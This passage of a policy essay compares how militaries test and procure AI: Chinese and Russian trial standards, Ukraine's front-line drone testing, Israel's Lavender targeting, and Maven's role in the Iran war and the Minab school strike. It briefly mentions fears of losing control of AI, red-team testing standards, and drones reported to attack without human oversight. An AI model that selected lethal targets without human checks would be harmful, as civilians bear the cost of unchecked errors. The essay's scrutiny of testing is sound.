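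Britain has the most detailed rules and the clearest gap between its rules and its purchasing. CSIS found that the ministry has not yet written concrete contract terms for the duties in JSP 936 to monitor AI and assure it after changes. The ministry's standard conditions cover patents and technical documents but not training data or a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. If a supplier retrains a model, JSP 936 requires the team to retest it, but the contract may not entitle the team to the data it needs. The ministry has built a test site, the AI Model Arena, for trying models in realistic and hostile conditions. In 2026 the site was still a pilot without permanent funding, although the three-month purchasing lane was already open.

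Twenty-six suppliers have places on a £900 million framework to provide AI decision support for the army. The programmes may be testing their products well, but a buyer in a hurry can, without asking for a waiver, sign a contract that makes the directive hard to follow.

India had a similar problem with timing. The ministry revised its purchasing procedure in April 2024 to cover AI projects, six months before ETAI existed, so that version could not make the framework a condition of purchase. In June 2025, soon after India's fighting with Pakistan, the ministry announced 13 emergency contracts worth about 20 billion rupees, some of them for loitering munitions, which circle over an area before attacking. It did not say in the announcement whether the munitions used AI or whether anyone had applied ETAI to them. Japan's guideline calls for case-by-case decisions on projects that had already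 begun, so some of the first AI-equipped weapons its forces receive may never go through the full set of reviews.

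## China and Russia: what can be known about their testing

China and Russia reveal less about their testing than the five democracies do, and the gaps in their public records are nearly opposite. Russia's defence ministry adopted a concept for military AI in 2022, but its purchases are mostly secret. China has published thousands of tenders and some of its test standards, but by 2025 it had issued no strategy document devoted to military AI, according to Puranen and Kukkola.

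Outsiders have to work with four kinds of evidence, each with its own weakness.

| Evidence | China | Russia | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official rules | Regulations on equipment trials; standards for acceptance and software | The 2022 concept and papers for UN talks; many trial standards are restricted | Units may not follow them |
| Procurement records | Thousands of tenders from 2023 and 2024 | Very few | They record orders, not performance |
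| Professional articles | Many, including some on testing | Many on theory, few on trials | Censorship, and authors who may not know about secret programmes |
| Foreign inference | Needed for fielded systems | Needed for most questions | Hard to check |

An army can test its weapons thoroughly without publishing anything, and some of the documents that are available cite others that are harder to find. One Chinese acceptance standard cites seven other standards and a 2022 regulation. A copy is in the online repository of the National Space Science Center, a research institute in Beijing, so what foreigners can read depends partly on what a library happened to upload.

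### Chinese rules for ordinary equipment

China's basic rules on equipment trials took effect on 10 February 2022. They have 56 articles in 11 chapters, according to CGTN's *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military equipment experiment, assessment* (2022). The official Chinese summary describes five steps: performance tests, official approval of the equipment's technical state, operational tests by troops, official approval for fielding, and continued assessment by the army once the equipment is in service. This order is close to the British and American one.

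The last step is meant to make use of ordinary training. *Research on the Design Method of Equipment in Service Assessment Subjects* (Zhou, 2022), from an academy of the Chinese armoured forces, proposes combining the assessment with exercises and routine management. This saves money, but a unit on exercise tests its equipment only in the ways the exercise requires.

In July 2023 the Equipment Development Department of China's Central Military Commission issued *Requirements for equipment inspection and acceptance*, a standard on how the military accepts equipment from factories. Military representatives, who oversee suppliers for the armed forces, inspect the equipment. They may work alone, with the maker, or through an outside laboratory, but must always reach their own verdict. A product that fails goes back to the maker, who must find the cause and may then resubmit it for stricter inspection.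 If it fails again, the representatives reject it and stop accepting the product until a higher military office lets them resume. Serious faults in equipment already with the troops can also halt acceptance.

An official rule therefore makes these inspectors independent of the manufacturer. They still belong to the military that ordered the equipment, and under the standard they report only to military offices. The rule also allows equipment, with approval, to leave the factory before inspectors have finished. They then complete the remaining checks during the troops' training.

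The standard doesn't mention AI, and acceptance inspection suits AI badly. Inspectors check whether each item matches an approved design, which matters for shells because batches vary in quality. But copies of a trained model are identical. If the approved model mistakes tractors for tanks, every copy will match the design and make the same mistake.

China's military software standards are more relevant, although they too were written for ordinary programs. The PLA General Armament Department's *General requirements for military software quality assurance* (2013) replaced a standard from 1988. The CMC Equipment Development Department's *Military software configuration management* (2021) covers tracking versions and changes, which is necessary for knowing which version a test result applies to. GJB 5000B sorts organisations that develop software into five levels of maturity. *机载软件标准GJB 5000B与DO-178C对比分析研究*,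 a Chinese comparison of this standard with the international one for civil airliners, explains that the civil standard grades software by its safety requirements, while GJB 5000B grades the developer. A high GJB 5000B rating therefore does not guarantee that a developer's model is good.

China also revised its rules on military equipment research in 2025. According to Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (2025), the new version covers quality control and acceptance procedures and calls for high-quality, efficient and low-cost work. The announcement gives no order of priority for when these aims conflict.

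### Standards for AI, from a professional society

In 2020 Chinese engineers were still discussing which standards AI weapons would need. Xu (2020), writing from a state-owned defence electronics company, proposed a framework for these standards in *Research on the standard system framework of intelligent weaponry*. The most detailed public guidance since then seems to come from a professional society, the Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), rather than from the military.

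Under CICC's *Technical requirements for functional safety of complex intelligent systems* (2025), developers should analyse hazards, attack the model with altered inputs, inject faults and have red teams try to provoke dangerous output. After each update, they must work out what the change could affect and repeat a full set of regression tests, which check that old functions still work. Among the democracies in the previous section, only Britain has a comparable public rule on updates.

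The standard is not a military rule, however. Its drafters include research and test centres of the state shipbuilding, ordnance and electronics groups, but its examples are mostly civilian, such as pedestrians and traffic laws. It defines many numerical measures without setting pass marks for them.

A companion standard, CICC's *Technical requirements for testability of complex intelligent systems* (2025), grades how easy a system is to test, from A (at least 0.90) to E (below 0.60). The score is a weighted average of nine qualities, and experts choose the weights for each system. In a simplified example with only two qualities, a system that scores 0.95 for reproducibility and 0.55 for coverage of important situations would get 0.87, a B, if the weights were 0.8 and 0.2, but 0.67, a D, if they were 0.3 and 0.7. As printed, the formula for the "probability" that test data are contaminated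 counts the cases without contamination, so a perfectly clean test programme would score 1. An engineer who applied the formula would probably notice the error, so few may have used it before publication.

These documents are good evidence that Chinese arms engineers know modern methods of testing AI. Some military testers know them too, since the test and training base of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology helped draft the society's 2025 standard for wargaming algorithms. The documents do not show whether weapons programmes use these methods. The PLA may have stricter AI standards that it keeps secret, or it may have none.

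### What the tenders ask for

The best procurement evidence comes from Georgetown's CSET. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They identified the requests using keywords and a language model, then read a large subset themselves, concentrating on command, intelligence and targeting.

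Some requests contain figures that a tester could check. One specified a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Others specified cameras that could identify a face turned 60 degrees to the side with up to 97% accuracy, or that had an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, a supplier would need about 30 million independent trials without an error, which would take more than 800 years at 100 trials a day. Software can compare millions of stored photographs in an afternoon, but such comparisons are far from independent and don't show how a camera would perform at a guard post in fog. The PLA may have copied the one-in-10-million figure from a manufacturer's brochure.

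Some tenders also sought data and tools for testing. One request for software to detect faked videos included three benchmark datasets and four detection models, and another asked for tools to test encryption against quantum computers. Probasco and colleagues did not count how many tenders required trials or reliability figures, so it is unclear from their study whether such requirements are common or rare.

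Many of the tenders gave suppliers only three to six months, which leaves little time for long trials. But the budgets were small, and the researchers found no request for a major weapon. They think the PLA was mostly buying experiments, for which a short deadline is reasonable. Britain and the United States have set similarly short deadlines for buying AI. The three countries have quite different military traditions, and the most likely reason for their similar deadlines is the pace of commercial software.

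The range of suppliers makes testing harder. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, 1,222 of which won only one. Most of the top winners were still state-owned companies and research institutes, but a firm with a single contract may never have worked to a military standard. The acceptance standard partly allows for this by suggesting outside laboratories for civilian products.

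The PLA also buys language models that companies trained for the general public, according to CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Buyers of such models, including the Pentagon, may not know what data the models learned from.

The procurement records indicate that the PLA buys AI quickly and widely and sometimes sets measurable requirements, but they cannot show what happens between delivery and fielding. Other researchers cannot easily check these findings, because the tenders are no longer online and CSET withholds references to individual documents.

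### Engineers who doubt their own systems

Chinese specialists have openly criticised the state of testing. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) collected 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. People at the PLA and its academies wrote 20 of these, and those in the arms industry wrote 16.

Their first complaint is about data. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy said that China's military still keeps some records on paper and seldom digitises them. Others complained that the services do not know what data they hold or cannot share it. Even if China had more battle data, it would be hard to use, because confusion and enemy deception make it difficult to label what the sensors recorded.

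They also worry about opaque models, because officers who cannot see why a system recommends an attack may refuse to trust it or trust it too much. Several authors fear that people could lose control of AI systems, and that unreliable ones could hit civilians or friendly troops, or start a war by mistake.

They wrote that no programme can test an autonomous weapon in every situation, that trials are expensive and sometimes dangerous, and that China lacked testing standards. They asked for shared datasets for testing AI-guided missiles and for special ranges for uncrewed equipment. Some wanted every supplier to test its own component before assembly, though a drone that works alone might still fail in a swarm.

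These doubts may not be representative. The 59 articles are 45% of the collection, and Bresnick chose them because they discussed problems. The search terms, which included "deterrence" and "strategic stability", favoured authors who think about danger. He also treated recommendations as signs of weakness, so an article that called for better test standards counted as evidence that the existing ones were poor. Censorship, however, hides some problems, since an officer who knows of a failed trial is unlikely to publish it. The articles are sound evidence that informed Chinese authors considered testing inadequate in 2020–22, but weak evidence of how the PLA tested any particular system, and some of the problems may have been fixed since.

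### No large war since 1979

China last fought a large war in 1979, when it invaded Vietnam, although clashes on that border continued through the 1980s. Some people think an army without recent combat experience might test more carefully, because it has no other way to learn what works and no war forcing it to hurry. Others think it might rely too heavily on simulation.

Chinese authors mostly worry that a system trained on exercise data may behave differently in war. Bresnick found several who wrote that exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. Some doubted that any amount of data could give a machine the equivalent of combat experience.

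Simulation can supply a very large number of trials. In 2025 researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported using the Chinese language model DeepSeek to generate 10,000 battlefield situations in 48 seconds. But simulated trials all depend on the assumptions of the simulator's builders. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the simulator misrepresents enemy jamming badly enough to hide a fatal flaw. That chance is still about 10% after 3,000 successful runs, or after three million.

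The PLA has tried to make its exercises harder. At the Zhurihe training base in 2014, a permanent "enemy" brigade won six of seven mock battles against visiting units, and state media reported the defeats. The PLA also studies other countries' wars, and in one tender it sought software to translate Ukrainian documents. Such material may help testers build better scenarios, though it contains little about a war at sea around Taiwan.

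A military's lack of combat experience is a result of history and may have nothing to do with culture. Japan has fought no war since 1945, and its guideline requires several reviews before an AI weapon goes into operation. American forces have fought repeatedly, but they too have no recent data on a naval war with an equal opponent. Professional articles support the view that China depends heavily on exercises and simulation, but they do not show whether this has made the PLA more or less careful.

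### Russia's trials and Russia's robots

Russia inherited a formal system of weapons trials from the Soviet Union. The defence ministry sets the requirements, and the developer builds a prototype and runs preliminary trials with military representatives present. A commission formed by the ministry then conducts state trials and recommends whether to accept the weapon into service. Once production begins, military representatives at the factory check the finished weapons. Many of the GOST RV standards behind this system are restricted, so outsiders know the order of the stages better than the criteria for passing them.

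Chatham House's *Military applications of artificial intelligence* (2021) describes a network of research bodies that Russia's defence ministry had built up over the preceding years, including a robotics research and testing centre founded in 2014 and ERA, a technology park on the Black Sea coast. By August 2022 the ministry also had a department for AI, under Vasily Yelistratov. According to TASS's *Russia uses Ukraine combat experience to improve weapon systems* (2022), the department's job was to speed up the use of AI in weapons. It is unclear whether it can delay a weapon that fails its trials.

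Russia's 2022 concept is hard to assess, but it is part of the country's declared culture because Russia circulated a version to the UN expert group in Geneva in 2023. Russian papers for those talks also list trials in realistic conditions among the ways to keep control of autonomous weapons, alongside limits on targets, time and area. Much of this could also appear in American or British policy. The papers show what Russia officially says it requires, but they don't give the number of trials or the permitted rate of failure.

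The best public example of a Russian trial is the one in Syria of the Uran-9, a small robotic tank with a 30 mm gun. In 2018 a researcher from a defence ministry institute described the results at a military conference in St Petersburg. Operators had lost contact with the vehicle 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. They could control it from only a few hundred metres away, and the gun sometimes fired late or not at all. In January 2019 the army was nevertheless reported to have accepted the Uran-9 into service. The maker said it had improved the vehicle, but there appears to be no public record of a new trial.

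People operated the Uran-9 by remote control, so the case is better evidence of how Russia accepts weapons than of how it tests AI. The trial seems to have been honest and fairly tough. The weak point was the ministry's later decision to accept the vehicle without explaining what had changed. Germany did something similar with Stark's drones, though its parliament at least limited the order.

Russian claims about fielded AI are hard to verify. In August 2022 Yelistratov said that AI was "present in all weapons, especially high-precision ones" (TASS, *Russian defense ministry introducing AI technologies in army*, 2022). This can be true only if AI includes older guidance software that matches a target to a stored image. Puranen and Kukkola report that in 2021 the government had named AI as a priority for an arms programme that would not begin until 2027.

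Procurement records could help show how far the plans have progressed, but most Russian defence orders are secret, and since 2017 the government has allowed the ministry to keep more of its purchases off the public website. Foreign analysts therefore have to infer the gap between plans and equipment from sanctions, budgets and wreckage, and they generally think it is large. Azure Forum's *Russian military debates AI development and use* suggests that sanctions on Russia's technology industry could frustrate its ambition to lead in military AI, and the title of Zysk's *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities* (2023), a study of Russian defence AI, implies a similar judgment. These assessments concern what Russia can build, and a country short of chips may still test carefully what it has.

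### Do authoritarian states care less about AI safety?

The published evidence mostly suggests that authoritarian states care no less than democracies about keeping their military AI under control, though many people in democracies assume otherwise. Chinese authors worry about losing control of AI in much the same terms as American officials do, and Bresnick presents this as a correction to some American accounts. Authoritarian rulers also have a strong selfish motive, because a weapon that its operators cannot control could threaten the leadership as well as the enemy.

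The argument is stronger for finding mistakes. Suppose a fielded system has a serious fault, and internal testers have a 30% chance of exposing it in a given year. If auditors, journalists and courts each have the same chance, and all four work independently, the chance that at least one of them exposes it rises to 76% (1 minus 0.7 to the power 4). These figures are invented, and the real channels overlap, since journalists often rely on auditors. But two countries with equally conscientious engineers could still have very different numbers of hidden faults if only one has these outside checks.

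China and Russia have internal checks. The PLA has its own auditors, who answer to the Central Military Commission, and both countries have military prosecutors. In July 2023, nine days after issuing the acceptance standard, the CMC's equipment department publicly asked for tips about corruption in procurement going back to October 2017. Li Shangfu, who had run the department for most of that time, lost his post as defence minister in October 2023, and the party expelled him in 2024 over bribery. An inspector's formal independence from suppliers offers little protection if his superiors take suppliers' money. The party took years to act on the corruption, and it has not published a list of the weapons affected.

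Democracies can also limit what the public learns about military testing. The Pentagon did so when it cut its test office and took the office's public reports offline, but American auditors and senators could still describe the damage in public. No Chinese or Russian institution could publicly criticise its defence ministry in this way without permission from above.

The claim that authoritarian states are careless is better supported in some parts than in others. Professional articles are evidence against the idea that Chinese specialists are indifferent to safety. Fewer such articles cover Russian trials, and the Uran-9 report describes only one case. Outsiders are less able to expose failures in either country because of how the two states are organised, and hardly anyone disputes this. Foreign observers also infer that the two countries' fielded AI is less well tested, which is plausible,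 but no public trial data confirm it.

### Culture or regime type?

Some of China's testing institutions follow foreign models. China based its system of military representatives on the Soviet one in the 1950s, and GJB 5000B's five levels follow an American scheme that Carnegie Mellon University developed for the Pentagon. A defender of the cultural explanation could attribute the secrecy, and the reliance on inspectors from within the military, to long traditions of centralised rule, but emulation explains the military representatives and the five levels better than anything in the military classics does.

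Openness about failure has also changed faster than strategic culture would be expected to change. In 2018 a Russian military researcher listed the Uran-9's faults at a conference, and the Russian press repeated them. Since March 2022, Russians have risked up to 15 years in prison for spreading what the state considers false information about the armed forces. China's main academic database cut off foreign access to dissertations and conference papers on 1 April 2023, two days after Bresnick took his snapshot of its journals. If later studies find fewer admissions of failure, these restrictions may be the reason, rather than a change in the quality of testing.

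"Authoritarian" is also a fairly broad label. Talmadge argues that a strong ruling party can risk realistic exercises, while a ruler who fears his own officers cannot. The defeats at Zhurihe fit the first case. If the purges since 2023 mean that Xi trusts his generals less, her theory predicts that the PLA's exercises and operational tests will become less realistic, even though Chinese tradition has not changed.

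Taiwan would make a useful comparison. Its armed forces share a language and much of their early history with the PLA, but they answer to an elected parliament, a free press and a separate branch of government that investigates officials. If Taiwan reports the failures of its military AI about as often as other democracies do, regime type explains China's silence about such failures better than Chinese culture does. If Taiwan is just as silent, the cultural explanation becomes somewhat more plausible, though an army that expects an invasion has other reasons to keep its weapons' faults secret.

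## What war does to testing habits

The PLA has not fought a large war since 1979, so it has had no chance to try out its AI in one. Ukraine, Russia, Israel and the United States have very different military traditions, and all four have used AI in combat since 2023. If war overrides tradition, their militaries should have begun to test in similar ways once the fighting started, and their peacetime controls should return as the danger passes.

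### The front line as a test range

In peacetime, an army normally tests a system, approves it and then fields it. In a long war, it often tests the system by fielding it. A developer gives a new guidance module to one or two drone units, whose crews fly it against the enemy and send back videos and complaints. The developer changes the software, sometimes within days, and the crews try again. If the module does well, the army buys thousands, and a much larger group of users finds further faults.

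This method is good at finding failures that are common and obvious to the user. If jamming brings down 40% of flights, 20 flights will almost certainly reveal the problem, and they expose the system to the enemy's actual jamming rather than a tester's guess at it. A crew that can't work the controls in gloves will report the problem the same day.

Rare errors are harder to find. A module that attacks the wrong vehicle once in 1,000 flights has only about a 10% chance of doing so in its first 100. Even if it does, the crew may not notice, because the software often takes over the final approach just when jamming cuts the video link, and the impact destroys the drone.

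Harm to civilians may not count as a failure. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, describes an attack in Syria in 2019, during the raid on the leader of Islamic State. Software from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System, detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, which made the attack a success as a test of detection. American helicopters fired on the vehicle, killing two farm workers and blowing off the arm of a third, who said they had been driving home from an olive press. The military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review.

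In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, a former American government adviser on civilian harm, says the biggest risk lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", not in whether a human or a machine decides.

Rewards can distort the feedback too. Ukraine gives drone units points for hits they can prove on video, and the units spend the points on new equipment. A unit that uploads 30 hits earns the same number of points whether it used 60 drones or 300, so the ministry gets a far better record of successes than of failures. Russia has paid its soldiers cash bonuses for destroyed equipment, which gives them a similar reason to report hits and leave out misses.

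### Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine inherited the same Soviet system of weapons trials as Russia. Ukraine's defence ministry still approves drones before buying them in bulk, but officials say the procedure now takes weeks instead of many months. Units also fly drones that volunteers bought for them, some of which the ministry never approved.

In September 2023 the ministry approved the Saker Scout, a drone whose maker said it could recognise 64 types of Russian equipment. The next month, New Scientist reported that these drones had carried out some attacks without human oversight. The ministry does not seem to have published any trial results.

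Most existing performance figures come from people who promote the technology. In July 2024 an official at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster, told Reuters that most units hit their targets with 30% to 50% of their small piloted drones, and predicted that AI guidance would raise this to about 80%. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised success from 10–20% to 70–80%. The two starting points differ, and neither figure comes with the number of flights or the conditions. Units also choose when to use the new equipment, so skilled crews and easy targets could account for part of the improvement.

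Homing in on a target a pilot has already chosen is also much easier than finding one. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting picks up less than half of targets because the enemy camouflages them. The Ukrainian companies in that report leave the final decision to strike to a person because they consider the risk to bystanders too high. So even an army fighting for its country's survival can constrain a system it has tested only lightly.

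In 2025 Ukraine began letting foreign firms test weapons on its front line. Under a Brave1 scheme that Reuters described that July, a firm sends its weapon and trains the users online, and Ukrainian units try it in combat and report back. In January 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, the new defence minister, said allies would be able to train their own AI on Ukrainian combat data.

Russia's practice is harder to follow. In August 2024 its defence ministry set up Rubikon, a centre whose crews fight, train others and try out new drones. This puts users and developers in close contact, much as Ukraine's system does, but under the ministry's direct control. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence published an analysis of the V2U, a Russian drone that it said could find and select targets on its own using an American Nvidia computer module. Wreckage can show which computer a drone carried, but not how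 often its software chose correctly. There appears to be no public record of how Russia tested the V2U before using it.

AI was only one of several answers to jamming. From 2024 Russian and then Ukrainian crews flew large numbers of drones on long fibre-optic cables, which jammers cannot affect. In early 2026 Russian crews were still fitting Starlink terminals to attack drones so that a pilot could stay in control, until SpaceX blocked unregistered terminals. Both sides used cables for the same practical reason, so Russia's use of cables and terminals is only weak evidence that centralised command had produced a strong distaste for autonomy there.

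The two armies share both a war and a Soviet inheritance, and either could explain a similarity between them. In the Soviet system, weapons went through state trials before the military accepted them. Both armies now often send weapons to the front before such trials, which is hard to attribute to Soviet tradition. Imitation is another possible cause, because each side takes apart the other's drones.

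Ukraine and Russia differ most clearly in what outsiders learn about failures. In November 2024 Ukraine withdrew a large batch of defective mortar rounds after soldiers complained and journalists reported the fault, and investigators later detained managers of the factory. In Russia, two well-known drone operators died in September 2024 after their commander broke up their team and sent them on an infantry assault. They had recorded a video accusing him, and the defence minister ordered an inquiry once it spread. These are single cases and neither involved AI, but they suggest that Ukrainian soldiers can report bad equipment at less risk than Russian soldiers can. Ukraine's freer press and politics are the most likely reason. Its dependence on foreign donors, who want to know where their money went, may be another, but two countries are too few to tell how much each contributes.

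### Twenty seconds per target

Israel's military used several AI systems to recommend targets in Gaza, including the Gospel, which proposes buildings, and Lavender, which rates how likely a person is to belong to an armed group. Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The military disputed the investigation's central claims.

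| | What the officers said | What the military said |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | It marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants | It is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack |
| Accuracy check | Staff checked several hundred names by hand, found about 90% correct, and then approved wide use | It uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one |
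| Human review | Often about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was a man | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| Civilian deaths | In the first weeks, up to 15 or 20 for a junior militant | Each strike requires its own assessment, and excessive expected harm rules it out |

The two accounts are partly compatible. The system could be a database that also ranks people, and the rules could require an independent examination even if officers spend only 20 seconds on it. But the accounts conflict on how much the officers relied on the machine, and no outside body has published an audit that would settle the question.

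If the officers' figures are right, the accuracy check was a real test, but its pass mark was too low. A 10% error rate across 37,000 names means that about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. With a sample of 300 names, the true number could plausibly be from about 2,500 to 5,000. The check also depended on the accuracy of the intelligence that staff compared the names with. The officers described errors involving police, civil defence workers and people who shared a militant's name or had acquired his old phone.

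Short reviews saved less time than one might expect. Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At five minutes each, the reviews would have taken about 3,100 hours, which 40 officers could finish in two working weeks. Five minutes might still be far too short for a decision to kill someone, but the calculation suggests that a staff shortage was not the reason reviews lasted only 20 seconds.

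Some of this fits Adamsky's portrait of Israeli officers as impatient with theory and quick to improvise. The New York Times reported in April 2025 that reservists who worked for American technology companies had helped an intelligence unit build new AI tools soon after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. But the main systems existed before the war. In 2023 Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army used to produce about 50 new targets a year, and that its targeting system had produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. According to Abraham's sources, Lavender became the basis for mass targeting about two weeks into the war.

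Israel's tradition of improvisation was the same before and after 7 October, so it can't by itself explain why the checks loosened that month. It may explain why a half-finished tool was available and why officers were comfortable using it. Ukraine, with its Soviet inheritance, improvised at least as much, so there is less need for an explanation specific to Israel. The urgency of war is a better explanation, although some of what looks like urgency may have been anger after the attack or a deliberate decision by political leaders to accept more civilian deaths.

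### Maven in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor reports that with Maven's help they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and suggests munitions and an angle of attack, but people approve the strikes. Language models such as Claude search and summarise documents for the system.

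The Pentagon had been trying out parts of this technology in combat for more than eight years. Shabibi, drawing on the journalist Katrina Manson's book about the project, dates the first use in Somalia to December 2017. The officer who led the work there told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than other American wars, which made it easy to experiment there but hard to learn about civilian harm.

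Airwars counted 64 alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived and 153 in the two years after, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026). The minimum estimate of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so more frequent strikes account for most of the increase in deaths. Maven may have had little to do with the rise in strikes, because President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia shortly before it arrived. The military still keeps secret which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot separate the two causes. The article concludes only that there is no evidence that the software reduced harm.

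Public figures on Maven's accuracy are scarce. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeats, Maven was roughly 60% accurate at identifying objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather. The software has probably improved since then.

The war with Iran could have produced much better figures. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes there. If someone found out what each strike hit, these would amount to about 4.5 times the 3,000 trials needed to show a failure rate below one in 1,000, in conditions no test range could match.

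### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media reported 182 dead. The school stood beside a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's ideological army, and had once been part of the same compound.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reports that by 11 March a preliminary American inquiry had attributed the strike to outdated targeting data. It argues that the military failed to take all feasible precautions. Accounts since then have disagreed about how much AI was to blame.

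*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) relies on former officers and people familiar with the campaign, who said the site was probably on a target list that analysts had built over decades. They said those analysts missed new walls and a separate entrance visible in satellite images. AI mostly helped with moving or unknown targets. A simple internet search could have turned up the school, so more AI might have prevented the strike.

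In July three sources gave CNN a more damaging account, saying that senior commanders had, for "expediency", bypassed warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date, Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst had also noted in 2019 that the site was a school, but in a tool with no link to the target database.

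Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that the unreleased Pentagon investigation lists reliance on AI-assisted targeting as a cause, along with old intelligence and old images. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (Stan, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, 2026).

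Most of these accounts are compatible. Some people entered the wrong information, others ignored the warnings, and nothing published so far indicates that a model mistook a school for a barracks. It is still unclear whether software that could process 1,000 targets in a day led commanders to demand 1,000, leaving too little time to check them. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that commanders use these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible. But the commanders could have decided to rush without any AI, and the American government itself had chosen the date of the attack.

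A test of the whole process might have caught the error, but more thorough testing of Maven's image recognition would not have. Testers could plant 50 known schools and clinics, mislabelled as military sites, in a copy of the target database and count how many the staff catch while working at a wartime pace. This would measure automation bias as well as data quality, and it would cost little compared with a single day of the war.

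Amodei's uncertainty also shows that developers learn less from combat testing when the user keeps its operations secret. A Ukrainian drone maker may hear from a crew within hours, but Anthropic apparently learned nothing from the strike that it could use to change Claude. Lessons about one model may also not apply to another, and in June an American legal brief disclosed that the military was using xAI's model Grok in Project Maven for operations against Iran, according to Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*.

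### An inquiry without a report

The military itself also seems to have learned little from the attack on Minab. American forces usually assess a strike in three stages. The first two, on whether it hit and damaged the intended target, were complete within a week. In the third, analysts review all the intelligence to work out what happened. They almost always do this after a notable strike, but Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered it by early July. Central Command had also "locked down" interviews that could have helped officers who were still choosing targets.

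An American official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that the strike called for an investigation by someone outside Central Command, which was meant to replace the third stage, and that the delay came from failures that went back years. This plausibly explains a long investigation, but it is a weaker reason for keeping interim lessons from the people conducting strikes.

The investigator sent a report to Central Command in April. In May the head of the command told Congress that the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). By October the Pentagon planned to hold the report back until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The findings were still secret on 26 November.

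In 1988 the Pentagon published its report on the *Vincennes* less than seven weeks after the cruiser shot down the Iranian airliner. The report had serious gaps, but officers and engineers could read and challenge it. In 2026 the country, the adversary and arguably the strategic culture were the same, but no report was public after nine months. Political leaders' willingness to admit a mistake explains the difference better than tradition does. An admission was also easier in 1988 because the United States was not openly at war with Iran.

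### Which habits converged

The four armies became alike in some respects. All of them put AI into use before anyone had published evidence that it was reliable, and all learned more about what it hit than about what it should not have hit. In the Israeli and American cases, insiders describe staff rushing or bypassing human checks. These similarities appeared despite traditions as different as Soviet centralisation, Israeli improvisation and American legalism, which is fairly good evidence for the war explanation.

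The pace that leaders demand seems to affect testing more than the danger they face. Ukraine was fighting for its existence, while Iran could not threaten the survival of the United States. If armies relaxed their tests in proportion to the threat, the Americans should have kept more of theirs. Much of the American loosening also came before the war.

The armies still differed in their openness and their contact with developers. Ukrainian makers publicly discuss what their drones do badly, and the ministry invites foreigners to watch. Russia, Israel and the United States disclosed much less about their systems, although Israel and the United States are democracies with a free press. Secrecy about targeting intelligence may account for some of the difference, because a flaw in a cheap drone is less sensitive than a flaw in a national target list.

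Peacetime controls have not visibly returned in any of the four countries, but most have had little peacetime in which to restore them. Israel had less than five months between the Gaza ceasefire of October 2025 and the war with Iran. The United States added a control after an earlier war, but a new government weakened it in peacetime, before another war could test it. In August 2021, in the last days of the war in Afghanistan, an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. Reporters exposed the error, and by 2023 the Pentagon had a plan to reduce civilian harm and Congress had required a centre to support it. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) notes that Congress created a special office for this purpose, which Hegseth cut back soon after taking office in 2025.

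In March, after Minab and in the same month as the preliminary finding, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status that secures long-term funding. That status could eventually bring regular testing too, but Hudson points out that no rule requires a pause or an independent audit after a strike that kills many civilians.

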